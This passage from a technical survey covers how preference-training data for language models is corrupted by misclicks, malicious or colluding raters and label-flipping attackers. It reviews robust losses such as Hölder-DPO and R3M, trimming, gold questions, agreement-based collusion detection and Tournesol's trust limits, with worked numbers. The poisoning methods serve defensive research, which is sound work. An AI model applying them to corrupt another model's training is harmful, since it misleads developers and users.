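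But the labels can't show whether detailed answers are better or raters are biased towards them. Adding 1 to the score of every detailed answer and subtracting 1 from every rater's θ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Fitting the model therefore requires a convention, for example that the biases average zero. For the ten raters who disagreed about detail and brevity, this gives detailed answers an advantage of 0.88, or a 71% chance of being preferred. That is close to the 66% in the raw labels and far from the 90% that inversion produced. The convention weights all raters equally in defining what counts as unbiased, which is a choice about fairness that more data can't settle.

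### A separate scale for each rater

When raters give scores instead of choosing between answers, some of their disagreement comes from using the scale differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models rater *j*'s score for an answer as α<sub>j</sub>*r* + β<sub>j</sub> plus noise, where *r* is a shared reward model's score, α<sub>j</sub> is the rater's slope and β<sub>j</sub> is an offset for generosity. Estimates from a handful of ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls them towards the population average:

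$$\hat\alpha_j=\omega_j\,\alpha_j^{\text{own}}+(1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{pop}},\qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

τ² is the variance of true slopes between raters, and *V*<sub>j</sub> is the uncertainty in this rater's own estimate. The offset gets the same treatment.

Adjusting the shared reward model's scores with a positive slope and an offset for each rater reduced the typical error in predicting a rater's scores by 8.58%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100, across 1,394 raters in PRISM. Offsets alone reduced it by 7.46%. The share of pairs ranked correctly did not change, because these adjustments cannot reverse the order of two answers. The method can therefore represent a harsh or cautious rater, but not one who prefers brevity when the shared reward model gives detailed answers higher scores.

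The method mainly harms people with few ratings. For the sparsest raters in PRISM, *V* was about four times τ², so ω was 0.2 and the population average had four fifths of the weight in their estimated slopes. The method needed at least five ratings per rater to improve on a common scale, and it made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters where rare, extreme views matter, because the method moves those raters towards the average too.

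### Separate scores for separate groups

To represent opposite preferences, a model needs more than one set of scores. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) takes this furthest by predicting every rater's labels individually, which requires many labels from each. A mixture model assumes instead that each rater belongs to one of a few groups. If *s*<sup>g</sup> are the scores for group *g*, and π<sub>g</sub> is its share of raters, then

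$$P(\text{labels of rater }k)=\sum_g \pi_g\prod_{i}\sigma\big(s^g_{\text{chosen}}-s^g_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

where the product runs over that rater's comparisons. EM can fit this model by alternating between the groups' scores and the probability that each rater belongs to each group.

In the example of two groups that differ on a fifth of comparisons, the minority would no longer look unreliable. Raj reports that P-GenRM, which clusters users around learned prototypes, predicted ratings on PRISM better than PEBS did, though it needs extra computation for each prediction.

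Only comparisons on which the groups disagree can be used to infer a rater's group. If each rater follows their group's preference 90% of the time, one such comparison changes the odds on membership by a factor of nine, but a rater with ten random comparisons has an 11% chance of seeing no disputed ones. The scores also become less certain, with standard errors more than twice as large as those from the pooled data for a minority that supplies 20% of the labels. Adding groups never worsens the best fit to the training labels, so a developer needs another way to choose how many to use, such as testing predictions on held-out labels.

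Some groups may exist only because the instructions were vague. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both raters would be consistent, and clearer instructions would help more than a second set of scores.

Zhang and colleagues train a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer, without dividing raters into groups. It was better than standard reward models at telling comparisons on which raters disagreed from those on which they agreed, raising the area under the ROC curve by 0.16 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The distribution shows that people disagree about an answer but not which people, and a few dishonest raters would widen it just as a real minority would.

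Malicious raters create a worse problem for mixture models. If 5% of raters reverse every answer, a scaled model fitted to an otherwise reliable panel gives them negative reliability. A mixture model can give them their own group, in which they look highly reliable because they agree with one another. The harm depends on how the developer combines the groups. The attackers have 5% of the influence if groups are weighted by size, but they can block any answer if answers must satisfy every group. Requiring a minimum group size doesn't help, because a group of paid attackers and a genuine minority can be equally large and give identical labels.

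A mixture can help detect raters who lie only about a single product. The Dawid–Skene model misses their lies because their average accuracy is high. If enough of them tell the same lies, a mixture can place them in a group whose scores differ from everyone else's only where that product appears. A developer could then investigate the group, though its members might turn out to be customers who like the product.

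## Loss functions that limit the pull of extreme errors

A developer can also limit the effect of gross errors without estimating each rater's reliability, by choosing a suitable loss function. The loss function determines how much each label influences the model during training. Some loss functions give a label little influence when it is very improbable under the model, regardless of who gave it.

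As an error becomes more extreme, its influence on an estimate can grow without limit, as with the mean, stay below a ceiling, as with the median, or fall back to zero. An estimator of the last kind is called redescending. Kanamori and Fujisawa (2018), in *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications*, note that an estimator can have the lowest possible ceiling without being redescending. The median is an example when the data follow a bell curve. In the earlier example of five measurements, the mistyped 631 has the same effect on the median as 6.35 would, but it would have almost no effect on a redescending estimator.

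### Where the logistic loss levels off

Let *g* be the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the recorded loser. The Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(*g*), and its pull on *g*, meaning the size of its gradient, is σ(−*g*). If a rater picks the worse answer when the true gap is 2, then *g* = −2 and the pull is 0.88. At a true gap of 10, the same mistake has a pull of 0.99995. The pull never exceeds 1, so the most extreme error has about twice the pull of a label on a tie. However, the pull does not redescend, which means it does not fall back toward zero as errors become more extreme.

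This ceiling applies only to an error's pull on the gap, and in a scaled model the same error can pull the rater's estimated reliability without limit.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, derived influence functions for DPO and four variants. They concluded that none of the five is redescending, which would require an error's pull to fall toward zero as the error becomes more extreme. Under IPO, which uses a squared error, the pull has no upper limit. cDPO and rDPO correct for flipped labels using a single flip rate for the whole dataset. With an assumed rate of 10%, the pull of an extreme error levels off at 0.9 under cDPO and 1.125 under rDPO, compared with 1 under DPO.

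The fourth variant, Dr. DPO, guards against the worst case among datasets similar to the observed one. Its entry in the comparison looks mistaken, because differentiating the formula that Fujisawa and colleagues give for it shows that each label's pull includes a factor that falls to zero. This factor is σ(*g*)<sup>1/β′</sup>, where β′ is a positive constant. The flip model is also redescending when its flip rate is above zero, and Crowd-BT has used it since 2013.

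### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues propose Hölder-DPO, which replaces DPO's measure of fit with one from a more robust family that Kanamori and Fujisawa had introduced. In the Hölder-DPO paper's analysis, this change multiplies each label's pull by σ(*g*)<sup>γ</sup>, where γ is a constant that the developer sets (2 by default) and is unrelated to a rater's reliability. The table gives the pull of a wrong label.

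| Gap | DPO | Flip model, 10% flips | Weight σ(*g*)² | DPO pull × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.050 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0004 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Only the changes down a column matter, because changing the learning rate would rescale the whole column. The flip model's pull peaks near a gap of 1 and then fades. The Hölder weight already cuts the pull sharply at a gap of 2, where honest raters often make mistakes.

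Hölder-DPO's training loss approximates an integral with an average over the observed labels. Its gradient gives each label a pull proportional to σ(*g*)<sup>γ</sup>(1 − σ(*g*))², which is also redescending. With γ = 2, a label and its reverse pull equally hard in opposite directions at any given gap. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, their labels therefore outweigh the other 40 at every gap, and training keeps widening the gap, whereas DPO would stop at log(60/40) = 0.41.

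This symmetry helps explain why the method tolerates random flips so well, since flipping less than half leaves the majority on the same side. But it also discards information about how strong a preference is. Short training and parameters shared across comparisons should limit this effect in practice.

In the most controlled test, Fujisawa and colleagues trained GPT2-large on 10,000 comparisons to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers reversed 10% to 40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the rate rose. On OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, with 40% of labels reversed, an 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 63.1% with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO and 58.0% with DPO. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the win rates were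 64.7%, 62.0% and 60.2%.

### Errors must look unlikely

Hölder-DPO also estimates the contamination rate, without any clean data. The idea comes from *Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models* (2013), which multiplies the model's probabilities by an extra constant. If the loss ignores the bad data, this constant should settle at the share of good data. The estimate of the contamination rate then reduces to

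$$\hat\varepsilon = 1-\frac{\overline{\sigma}\;\cdot\;\overline{\sigma^{\gamma}}}{\overline{\sigma^{1+\gamma}}}$$

where each bar is an average of σ(*g*), or of a power of it, over the dataset. If the estimate is 20%, the method flags the fifth of the comparisons with the lowest σ(*g*).

The derivation assumes that mislabelled comparisons have probabilities close to zero under the correct model. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and γ = 2. If every pair is easy, with probabilities of 0.99 for the right label and 0.01 for the wrong one, the formula estimates that 19.8% are wrong. If every pair is close, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate is 3.4%. The method therefore suits gross errors but misses most errors near ties.

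The formula can also give a positive contamination estimate when there is no contamination. If half the pairs are easy, with correct labels that have probability 0.99, and the other half are exact ties with probability 0.5, the estimate is 16% even though no rater made a mistake. Any spread in the probabilities raises the estimate, including spread caused by some comparisons being harder than others.

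The controlled experiments mostly avoided close pairs. In the film-review test, Fujisawa and colleagues removed pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less before flipping any labels. They reported nearly perfect detection on Golden HH, where GPT-4 had widened the gaps between answers by rewriting the poor ones. Even in the film-review test, the estimated share of flipped labels was accurate only up to a true rate of 20%. At a true rate of 40%, the estimate was 24% with γ = 2, 41% with γ = 6 and 44% with γ = 8. Across the same three settings, the share of flagged labels that were wrong fell from 93% to 83% and then 79%.

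The best-known result is an estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's HH dataset are contaminated. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) had applied a different robust method to the same dataset in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* and found that only 1.2% of the comparisons needed a correction. Both figures depend on a tuning constant, so neither is a reliable count of mistakes.

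Fujisawa and colleagues read the comparisons that Hölder-DPO had flagged in HH and found many harmful requests for which both answers gave the requested information. The labels on these comparisons aren't necessarily misclicks, because the raters had to choose between two answers that should both have been refusals.

Removing the flagged comparisons still raised the win rates of all the methods tested, and plain DPO trained on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the full data. The filter may work partly by removing comparisons that contribute little to training, whether or not their labels are wrong.

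### R3M and its ceiling

Another approach adds a correction to each comparison and penalizes its size. Bukharin and colleagues called their version R3M. It models the recorded choice as having probability σ(*g* + δ<sub>i</sub>), where δ<sub>i</sub> is a shift for comparison *i*, and adds λ|δ<sub>i</sub>| to the loss. The best shift has a simple formula:

$$\delta_i=\max\{\log(1/\lambda-1)-g,\;0\}$$

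R3M applies no shift to labels that agree well enough with the model. For the others, the shift raises the predicted probability to exactly 1 − λ, which leaves a pull of λ. With λ = 0.2, for example, every label with a probability below 0.8 pulls with a strength of 0.2, no matter how far below. R3M therefore reduces the maximum influence of a label but is not redescending, because the pull does not fall back toward zero as errors become more extreme.

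In one test of R3M, which came close to the problem of gross errors, Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on comparisons and reversed the labels with the largest gaps in each batch. With 6.25% of labels reversed, R3M earned 29% of the ideal return on a hopping task, compared with 19% for the standard loss. R3M also did better on a four-legged walking task (92% compared with 88%) but slightly worse on a running task (90% compared with 94%). With a quarter of the labels reversed, neither method earned more than 26% on any task. The results varied widely across the ten runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

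Their theory guarantees accurate scores only if the share of bad labels shrinks as the dataset grows. If raters misclick at a constant rate, the error bound does not approach zero as more labels are collected.

### Flip rates that depend on the comparison

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduced FA-DPO, a flip model in which the flip probability varies between comparisons. A logistic regression predicts this probability from the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the language model and the scores that DPO gives them. If the predicted probability exceeds one half, training pushes the model towards the opposite of the recorded choice.

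In tests on Pythia-1B with 40% of the labels flipped, FA-DPO predicted 70.8% of clean test labels correctly on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons labelled by AI, while the next best method got 54.1%. On Golden HH the figures were 98.8% and 62.0%. But the flips came from a logistic model of the same kind as the one FA-DPO fits, and this model flipped every comparison to which it gave a high enough flip probability. The researchers gave FA-DPO only the length features to make the match less exact, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.935 with the true flip probabilities.

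The approach suits errors with a visible cause, such as fatigue from reading two long answers. If misclicks are unrelated to the features, the regression can learn only their average rate, and FA-DPO becomes a model with one flip rate for all comparisons. A group that prefers short answers is a worse problem, because the regression could treat that preference as a tendency to make mistakes when the lengths differ.

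### Reliability-Weighted DPO

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) replaces the rater's *q* in Crowd-BT's formula with a separate weight *w* for each comparison. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses the label.

With so many free weights, an unpenalized fit would reverse every label that contradicts the model's predictions. To prevent this, the fit includes a penalty of λ*u* − *u*²/(2*a*), where *u* = −log *w*, which stops growing once *u* reaches *a*λ. The penalty's slope at *u* = 0 keeps the weight at exactly 1 for any label that matches the model's prediction or contradicts it only mildly. Because the penalty has a maximum, strong enough evidence against a label can justify a full reversal.

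Luo and colleagues also calculate how reliably a reversed label can be detected from that label alone. If the true scores are known and a label is equally likely to be honest or reversed, the best possible test errs with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>gap</sup>), which is 12% at a score gap of 2 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. Finding every reversed label among *n* comparisons requires gaps of about log *n*, or 9.9 for a dataset of 20,000.

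Some of their simulations flipped labels only on pairs with a gap of at least 3.5, at rates of 5% and 10%. The method flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the clean ones, while a method with R3M's type of penalty flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 35% of the clean ones. Logistic regression that trimmed suspicious comparisons did about as well as the first method, flagging 94% of the flipped labels and 0.4% of the clean ones.

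A flip model with one rate for the whole dataset also recovered the direction of the true preferences nearly as well as the weighted method, with an angular error of 0.093 compared with 0.092. DPO's error was 0.150. For rare gross errors, a single rate seems to provide nearly all the benefit of thousands of separate weights.

Separating flipped from clean labels was much harder with a language model. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. The method flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the clean ones, so at a 10% flip rate about three quarters of the flagged labels were clean. At these settings, the update formula never lowers a weight below about 0.54, so the method discounts suspicious labels but does not reverse them.

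With 30% of its training labels flipped, the trained model still won 55.1% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels. DPO trained on the same flipped labels won 34.5%. But PLC-DPO, another method, won 54.0% even though it spread its corrections evenly over flipped and clean labels. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from softening the training in general rather than from finding the wrong labels.

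### Trimming before training

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a different defence, against an attacker who can flip at most *K* labels. In a log-linear model, flipping a comparison's label shifts the DPO gradient by the same distance whichever answer the rater chose. A developer can therefore rank the comparisons by potential damage before training and remove the top *K* or give them small weights. Croux and colleagues similarly ignored points with unusual explanatory values, whatever the outcome.

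Any attack with at most *K* flips can move the gradient only a provably limited distance from that of clean DPO. One part of this limit accounts for the flips that survive trimming, and the other for the clean data lost in trimming.

In the main experiment, a simulated attacker flipped 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. When the attacker chose the pairs with the largest potential damage, the KL divergence from the clean model fell from 0.155 to 0.018 with trimming and to 0.064 with the softer weighting. KL divergence is zero when two models give the same probabilities. This was the best case for trimming because it removed exactly the pairs that the attacker had flipped.

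An attack aimed at a particular target model was harder to stop. Trimming reduced the distance from 0.130 to 0.118 when both the defended and undefended models were also penalized for moving away from their starting point.

The developer has to guess *K*, and the guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low. If it is too high, trimming removes more good data, starting with the pairs whose answers differ most. Against smaller attacks, the harm from losing this data can outweigh the benefit of trimming. The method is a poor fit for occasional misclicks, because it would discard many correct labels on clear-cut pairs to remove a few wrong ones.

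### A weight for the comparison or for the rater

Weighting each comparison can keep a single extreme error from lowering a good rater's estimated reliability. In the scaled model, we could multiply each label's contribution to the reliability estimate by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance of a right answer. This would make the estimate redescending, meaning that an error's influence shrinks toward zero as the error becomes more extreme. For the rater who got 88 of 100 comparisons right at a gap of 2 and then made one error at a gap of 10, the weight reduces the extreme error's contribution from 10 to about 0.0005, and the estimated reliability stays at 1.00.

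The same leniency applies to a rater who is consistently wrong. If a rater judged ten pairs at a gap of 10 and got all ten wrong, the estimate would still be 1.00. The calculation treats each error as an isolated accident, even though ten errors in ten judgments are strong evidence of a problem.

A weight on each rater pools the evidence from all of that rater's labels. Suppose 5% of all labels are flips. A wrong label at a gap of 2 then has only a 28% chance of being a flip, so a method that considers each label separately would mostly accept it. But if one rater gives 88 such labels in 100, that rater is almost certainly reversing answers.

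A flip model with a separate *q* for each rater already combines the two kinds of weight. RE-PO computes the chance that a label is correct from both the rater's *q* and the model's probability for the label. For a wrong label at a gap of 5, this chance is 0.40 if the rater's *q* is 0.99 and 0.03 if it is 0.80. Even the better rater's wrong label therefore loses more than half its weight, while that rater's other labels keep nearly all of theirs.

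RE-PO's gains on MultiPref came from this combination, though the experiment didn't test the two kinds of weight separately. The combination still gives almost full weight to a trusted rater who lies about close pairs.

### Wrong starts and rare labels

When scores are a weighted sum of features, the logistic loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A redescending loss flattens out for extreme errors, so it can't be convex. An error the model makes early in training can therefore persist.

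Suppose 18 of 20 raters correctly prefer A, but the model starts with a gap of 5 in favour of B. Under DPO, the 18 correct labels pull at almost full strength and soon correct the model. Under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, the net pull towards A is only 0.07% of its value at a gap of zero, because the correct labels look like gross errors.

Luo and colleagues start from an ordinary DPO fit for this reason. Their proof requires this fit to point in nearly the right direction. They expect it to do so when labels are flipped at random, but not when the flips depend on the answers' features. In a test of FA-DPO with 20% of labels flipped, training the flip model first gave accuracies of 97% to 99%, versus 77% to 85% without this step. Trimming before training avoids the problem because fixed weights leave the loss convex.

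Correct labels can also be improbable under a model that has learned only the common pattern. Suppose most of 20,000 comparisons favour detailed answers, but 20 concern questions that ask for a single word, where raters rightly prefer the brief answer. If the model first learns to favour detail by a gap of 5, DPO would give those 20 labels the most weight, whereas Hölder-DPO's weight on each falls to 0.00004, and the model may never learn the exception.

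The same thing can happen to the consistent labels of a minority. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority's opinion as the truth and departures from it as noise. They consider this reasonable for tasks such as removing toxic content, but potentially harmful where people are forming opinions or deliberating.

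## Safeguards that do not rest on self-estimated reliability

A loss function that discounts improbable labels still relies on the consensus to identify them. Other safeguards use outside evidence about the raters or limit any one rater's influence on the result.

### Questions with known answers

The most direct check is to give raters some comparisons whose right answer the developer knows, such as the one about South Africa's president. These comparisons can reveal gross errors only if one response is much better than the other.

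Even careless raters are nearly always right on such questions, so it takes many of them to tell good and careless raters apart. Suppose a good rater errs on 1% of easy comparisons and a careless one on 5%. The number of errors in *n* questions follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(x\text{ errors})=\binom{n}{x}\,p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$$

The table shows how often a test would misjudge each kind of rater.

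| Questions | Errors needed to fail | Good raters who fail | Careless raters who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9.6% | 59.9% |
| 50 | 2 | 8.9% | 27.9% |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| 181 | 5 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

A test needs at least 181 questions to keep both the chance of failing a good rater and the chance of passing a careless one below 5%. The average MultiPref rater gave 184 labels, so a test that long would take up almost the whole workload. If 11 of the 227 raters were careless and the rest were good, it would still fail about eight good raters along with ten careless ones.

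The developer can save some questions by deciding as soon as the odds reach 19 to 1. A rater who gets the first 72 questions right then passes, and two errors in the first eight are enough to fail. Raters who guess or reverse their answers are much easier to catch, since a guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten questions in a row right.

A rater who recognizes the test questions can answer them honestly and lie on the rest. The questions are easy to recognize if the developer reuses a small set or if they are noticeably simpler than the others. The rater hired to promote a product doesn't need to recognize them, because he has no reason to lie on a test that never mentions the product. Ten questions on which the product clearly deserves to lose would test this rater much better than a hundred on other subjects.

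A "known answer" to the necklace question would penalize a subgroup for its tastes, which questions of fact don't do. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) makes a similar objection to using known answers for open-ended tasks, where several answers can be equally good.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a cheaper substitute, which is to have a stronger and a weaker language model answer the same prompt and treat the user's choice between them as evidence of the user's reliability. This can identify users who click at random, but it is too noisy to detect rare gross errors. If the stronger model gives the better answer 80% of the time, a rater who errs on 1% of comparisons would choose it 79.4% of the time, and one who errs on 5% would choose it 77.0% of the time. Telling these two raters apart with 95% confidence in each direction would take about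 3,200 comparisons.

### A small amount of trusted judgement

A developer without an answer key can still judge a few items personally. In the earlier example of four raters, the developer could not tell from the labels alone whether Ana and Ben or Carl and Dee were right on the comparisons that divided them. If a developer whose judgements are 90% accurate sides with Carl and Dee on one of these comparisons, the odds that they are the reliable pair become 9 to 1. A second judgement in their favour raises the odds to 81 to 1. Judging the six comparisons everyone agreed on would not help the developer choose between the pairs.

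Steinhardt and colleagues prove that this idea works at scale even when most raters are unreliable. They assume that a share α of the raters are reliable, meaning that they make independent errors and rank items in roughly the same order as the developer. The other raters can behave in any way, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Each rater scores a random selection of items, and the goal is to find the best share β of all items.

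Reliable raters form one large group with roughly similar rankings, and there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. The algorithm estimates each rater's list of top items, using a constraint that favours lists shared by many raters, and then selects the raters whose lists best match the developer's own scores on a random sample. The developer scores this sample last, so that malicious raters can't adapt to it.

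With at least 99% probability, the average quality of the chosen items is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. The work this requires does not grow with the number of raters or items, as long as the two numbers are equal:

$$\text{ratings per rater}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4},\qquad \text{ratings by the developer}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2}$$

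The developer's own ratings are essential when fewer than half the raters are reliable. A group of malicious raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern of answers exactly but shuffle which items the answers refer to. The developer could not then tell from the labels alone which group was reliable.

The constants in these bounds are unspecified. Suppose we set them to 1, half the raters are reliable, the goal is to find the best half of the items, and ε = 0.2. The developer must then provide about 150 ratings, which is practical, but each rater must provide 10,000. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number per rater is probably higher than necessary and that the developer's number is close to the minimum.

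The guarantee also concerns average quality, so it offers little protection against a lie about one product. If the method selects 1,000 items with ε = 0.05, up to 50 of them could be worthless items chosen in place of perfect ones. The method also uses the developer's taste as its standard instead of the majority's, so a subgroup that ranks items differently from the developer doesn't count as reliable, however consistent it is.

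### Agreement rates that reveal collusion

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, assume an honest majority instead of relying on trusted judgements. At least *n*/2 + 2 of the *n* raters must each have an error rate that is below one half and the same on every item. In a pool of 100, up to 48 raters can collude and choose which items to lie about.

Their method starts from how often each pair of raters agrees. If *e*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) is rater *j*'s chance of error on item *x*, and *e*<sub>j</sub> is its average over all items, then

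$$P(j\text{ and }k\text{ agree})=1-e_j-e_k+2e_je_k+2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(e_j(x),e_k(x)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when two raters tend to err on the same items. It is zero whenever either rater has a fixed error rate, so an honest rater has zero covariance with everyone. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that if *n*/2 + 2 of the *n* raters are honest, only one set of error rates is consistent with the exact agreement rates. If exactly half are honest, two sets can be consistent, each with a different half of the raters as the honest ones.

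In practice, agreement rates are estimated, and the guarantee weakens quickly as the estimates become less precise. If every agreement rate is within *b* of its true value, the estimated error rates are within a constant times *b*<sup>1/4</sup> of theirs. Because *b* shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items two raters share, halving the bound on the error rates takes 256 times as many shared items.

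Preference comparisons also violate the assumption that honest raters err independently, because raters err more often on close pairs. Suppose raters never err on half the comparisons and err 40% of the time on the other half. Their average error rate is 20%, but two raters agree on 76% of comparisons instead of the 68% that independent errors would produce. The extra agreement would lead a model with fixed error rates to underestimate the error rate as 14%.

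*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses the same kind of evidence but places fewer restrictions on honest raters, who can each have a full Dawid–Skene table. With *K* possible labels, an honest rater's agreement with everyone else depends on only *K*² numbers. The honest raters' columns in the table of agreement rates therefore share a simple pattern, and an algorithm looks for the raters who fit it. The algorithm needs more than *K*² honest raters, so at least five when there are two labels.

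The algorithm divides raters into two groups but does not identify which group is honest, so the developer must either assume an honest majority or know one trustworthy rater. Traganitis and Giannakis tested both versions on simulated data and on six real datasets with added adversaries. The version with one trusted rater was more accurate than the competing methods at most shares of adversaries, including some above one half. One of those competing methods, from *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020), assumes an honest majority. Traganitis and Giannakis have not proved that their method works.

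In these tests, the adversaries lied on a large share of items, up to 90% on the real data. When they lied on only a few and otherwise imitated honest raters, the algorithm put everyone in one group and detected nothing. To see why, suppose two colluding raters lie on the same 5% of comparisons and are right 80% of the time on the rest, with independent errors. Their overall accuracy is 76%. Independent raters of that accuracy would agree 63.5% of the time, while the colluders agree 69.6% of the time. With 100 shared comparisons, the sampling error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the 6.1-point difference could easily be chance, though it would be clear with 1,000.

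Someone who lies alone leaves no such trace, because there is no accomplice to agree with. Neither does a good rater who misclicks, so the method doesn't mistake isolated gross errors for an attack. A genuine minority stands out much more than the colluders do. Two minority raters who never make mistakes and depart from the majority on the same 20% of comparisons agree 100% of the time, compared with the expected 68%. As with a mixture model, the labels don't show whether such a group consists of attackers or of people with different tastes.

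### Medians of groups and removal of influential raters

Fang and colleagues propose two defences for numeric ratings. One keeps the estimated weights but limits their influence. For each item, it sorts the ratings from lowest to highest, splits them into groups, computes a weighted average within each group and takes the median of those averages.

Suppose ten honest raters give 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 30, and two malicious raters give 30. The honest average is 19.2. If the malicious raters have earned three times the weight of the others, the weighted average of all twelve ratings is 23.25. If the ratings are instead sorted and split into four groups of three, the group averages are 12, 18, 24 and 30, and their median is 21. The malicious raters still shift the result by taking up two places in the order, but their extra weight has no effect because all three ratings in their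 group are 30. The same procedure also protects an item from a good rater's typing slip.

The other defence measures how much the consensus changes when the developer leaves out each rater in turn, then removes the most influential raters. The developer must know that an attack is under way and how many raters are malicious. A truthful rater can also be influential, particularly one whose views differ from everyone else's, so this defence could remove members of a subgroup.

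Both defences reduced the errors that the attacks caused. Removal worked better, though it also used more information. On temperature forecasts with 30% malicious raters, the group-median method still had an average squared error of 14.57 on the targeted items, which corresponds to a typical shift of 3.8 degrees.

### Caps on a rater's weight

A cap on rater weights works without any estimate of who is malicious. In the earlier example, the liar has an average accuracy of 95% and a weight of 2.94, which outweighs two honest raters of 80% accuracy, whose combined weight is 2.77. If the developer caps every weight at 2.20, the value for a rater who is right 90% of the time, the two honest raters win whenever they agree. On the comparisons where the liar always lies, the model is then right 64% of the time instead of always wrong.

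If the rater really is an expert, the cap lowers accuracy only slightly, from 95% to 94.4%. The model would otherwise always follow the expert, but the cap allows the two other raters to overrule them.

The cap also prevents a perfect record from producing an infinite weight. In a scaled model, it limits the damage from a trusted rater's gross error. In the earlier example with 20 ordinary raters, one mistake by a rater with γ = 3 cut the estimated gap from 2.20 to 1.13. With a cap of γ = 1, the gap would have fallen only to 1.79. The cap would not restore the reliability that a good rater loses after such an error. That would require a minimum weight, which would also give careless raters more influence.

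Capping rater weights also helps minority subgroups. In the earlier example of two groups with different preferences, one majority rater with a weight of 3.89 outvoted two minority raters with weights of 1.39 each. Under a cap of 2.20, the two minority raters would prevail. With three raters per comparison, the minority would win as often as under plain voting.

### Limits on influence in Tournesol

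A cap on each account does little if an attacker can open a thousand accounts. Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which should be recommended more widely, therefore bases voting rights on identity instead of agreement. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which has run on the platform since September 2023.

Users with an email address from an organization that controls who gets one start with the maximum trust of 1. They can vouch for others, but only part of their trust passes on. A fully trusted user who vouches for one new account gives it a trust of 0.13. If that user instead vouches for 100 fake accounts, those accounts receive a combined trust of 0.76. Even if the fake accounts vouch for one another, one user's vouches can never create more than four times that user's own trust.

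Tournesol lets untrusted accounts vote but limits their combined voting rights on each video to 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of the users who compared it. If 30 fully trusted users and 1,000 untrusted accounts compare a video publicly, the untrusted accounts share 5 votes, about 14% of the total.

Few people rate most videos, so even a median can be easy to manipulate. If only one person has scored a video, the median is whatever that person says. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore require that adding or removing any one voter change a score by no more than a fixed amount *L*. Their regularized median satisfies this by choosing the score *z* that minimizes

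$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n |z-\theta_n|$$

where θ<sub>n</sub> is the score from voter *n*. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and each voter pulls against it with the same strength, however extreme their score.

With *L* = 0.1, a lone voter who gives a score of 1,000 moves the result only to 0.1. If ten honest voters all give 0.5, three attackers who give −100 don't change the result, and six lower it to 0.4. But items with few voters get scores too close to zero. Three honest voters who all give 0.5 produce a score of 0.3, and it takes five to reach 0.5.

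This rule limits the effect of typing slips and malicious raters. Like any median, though, it may ignore scores on the losing side, so a minority can lose its influence. Allouah and colleagues also provide a rule that equals the ordinary mean once enough people have voted, so a minority's scores count. For scores between −1 and 1 and *L* = 0.1, that takes 80 voters.

### Learning that gives raters no reason to lie

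A method is strategyproof if no rater can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their preferences. This helps with raters who lie to change how the chatbot behaves, but it does not protect against misclicks or people who only want to cause damage.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that some existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof. In one example, two raters judge answers with two features, here called detail and friendliness. One rater values only detail and the other only friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness. The two raters' values add up to 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so a method that maximizes the total chooses A.

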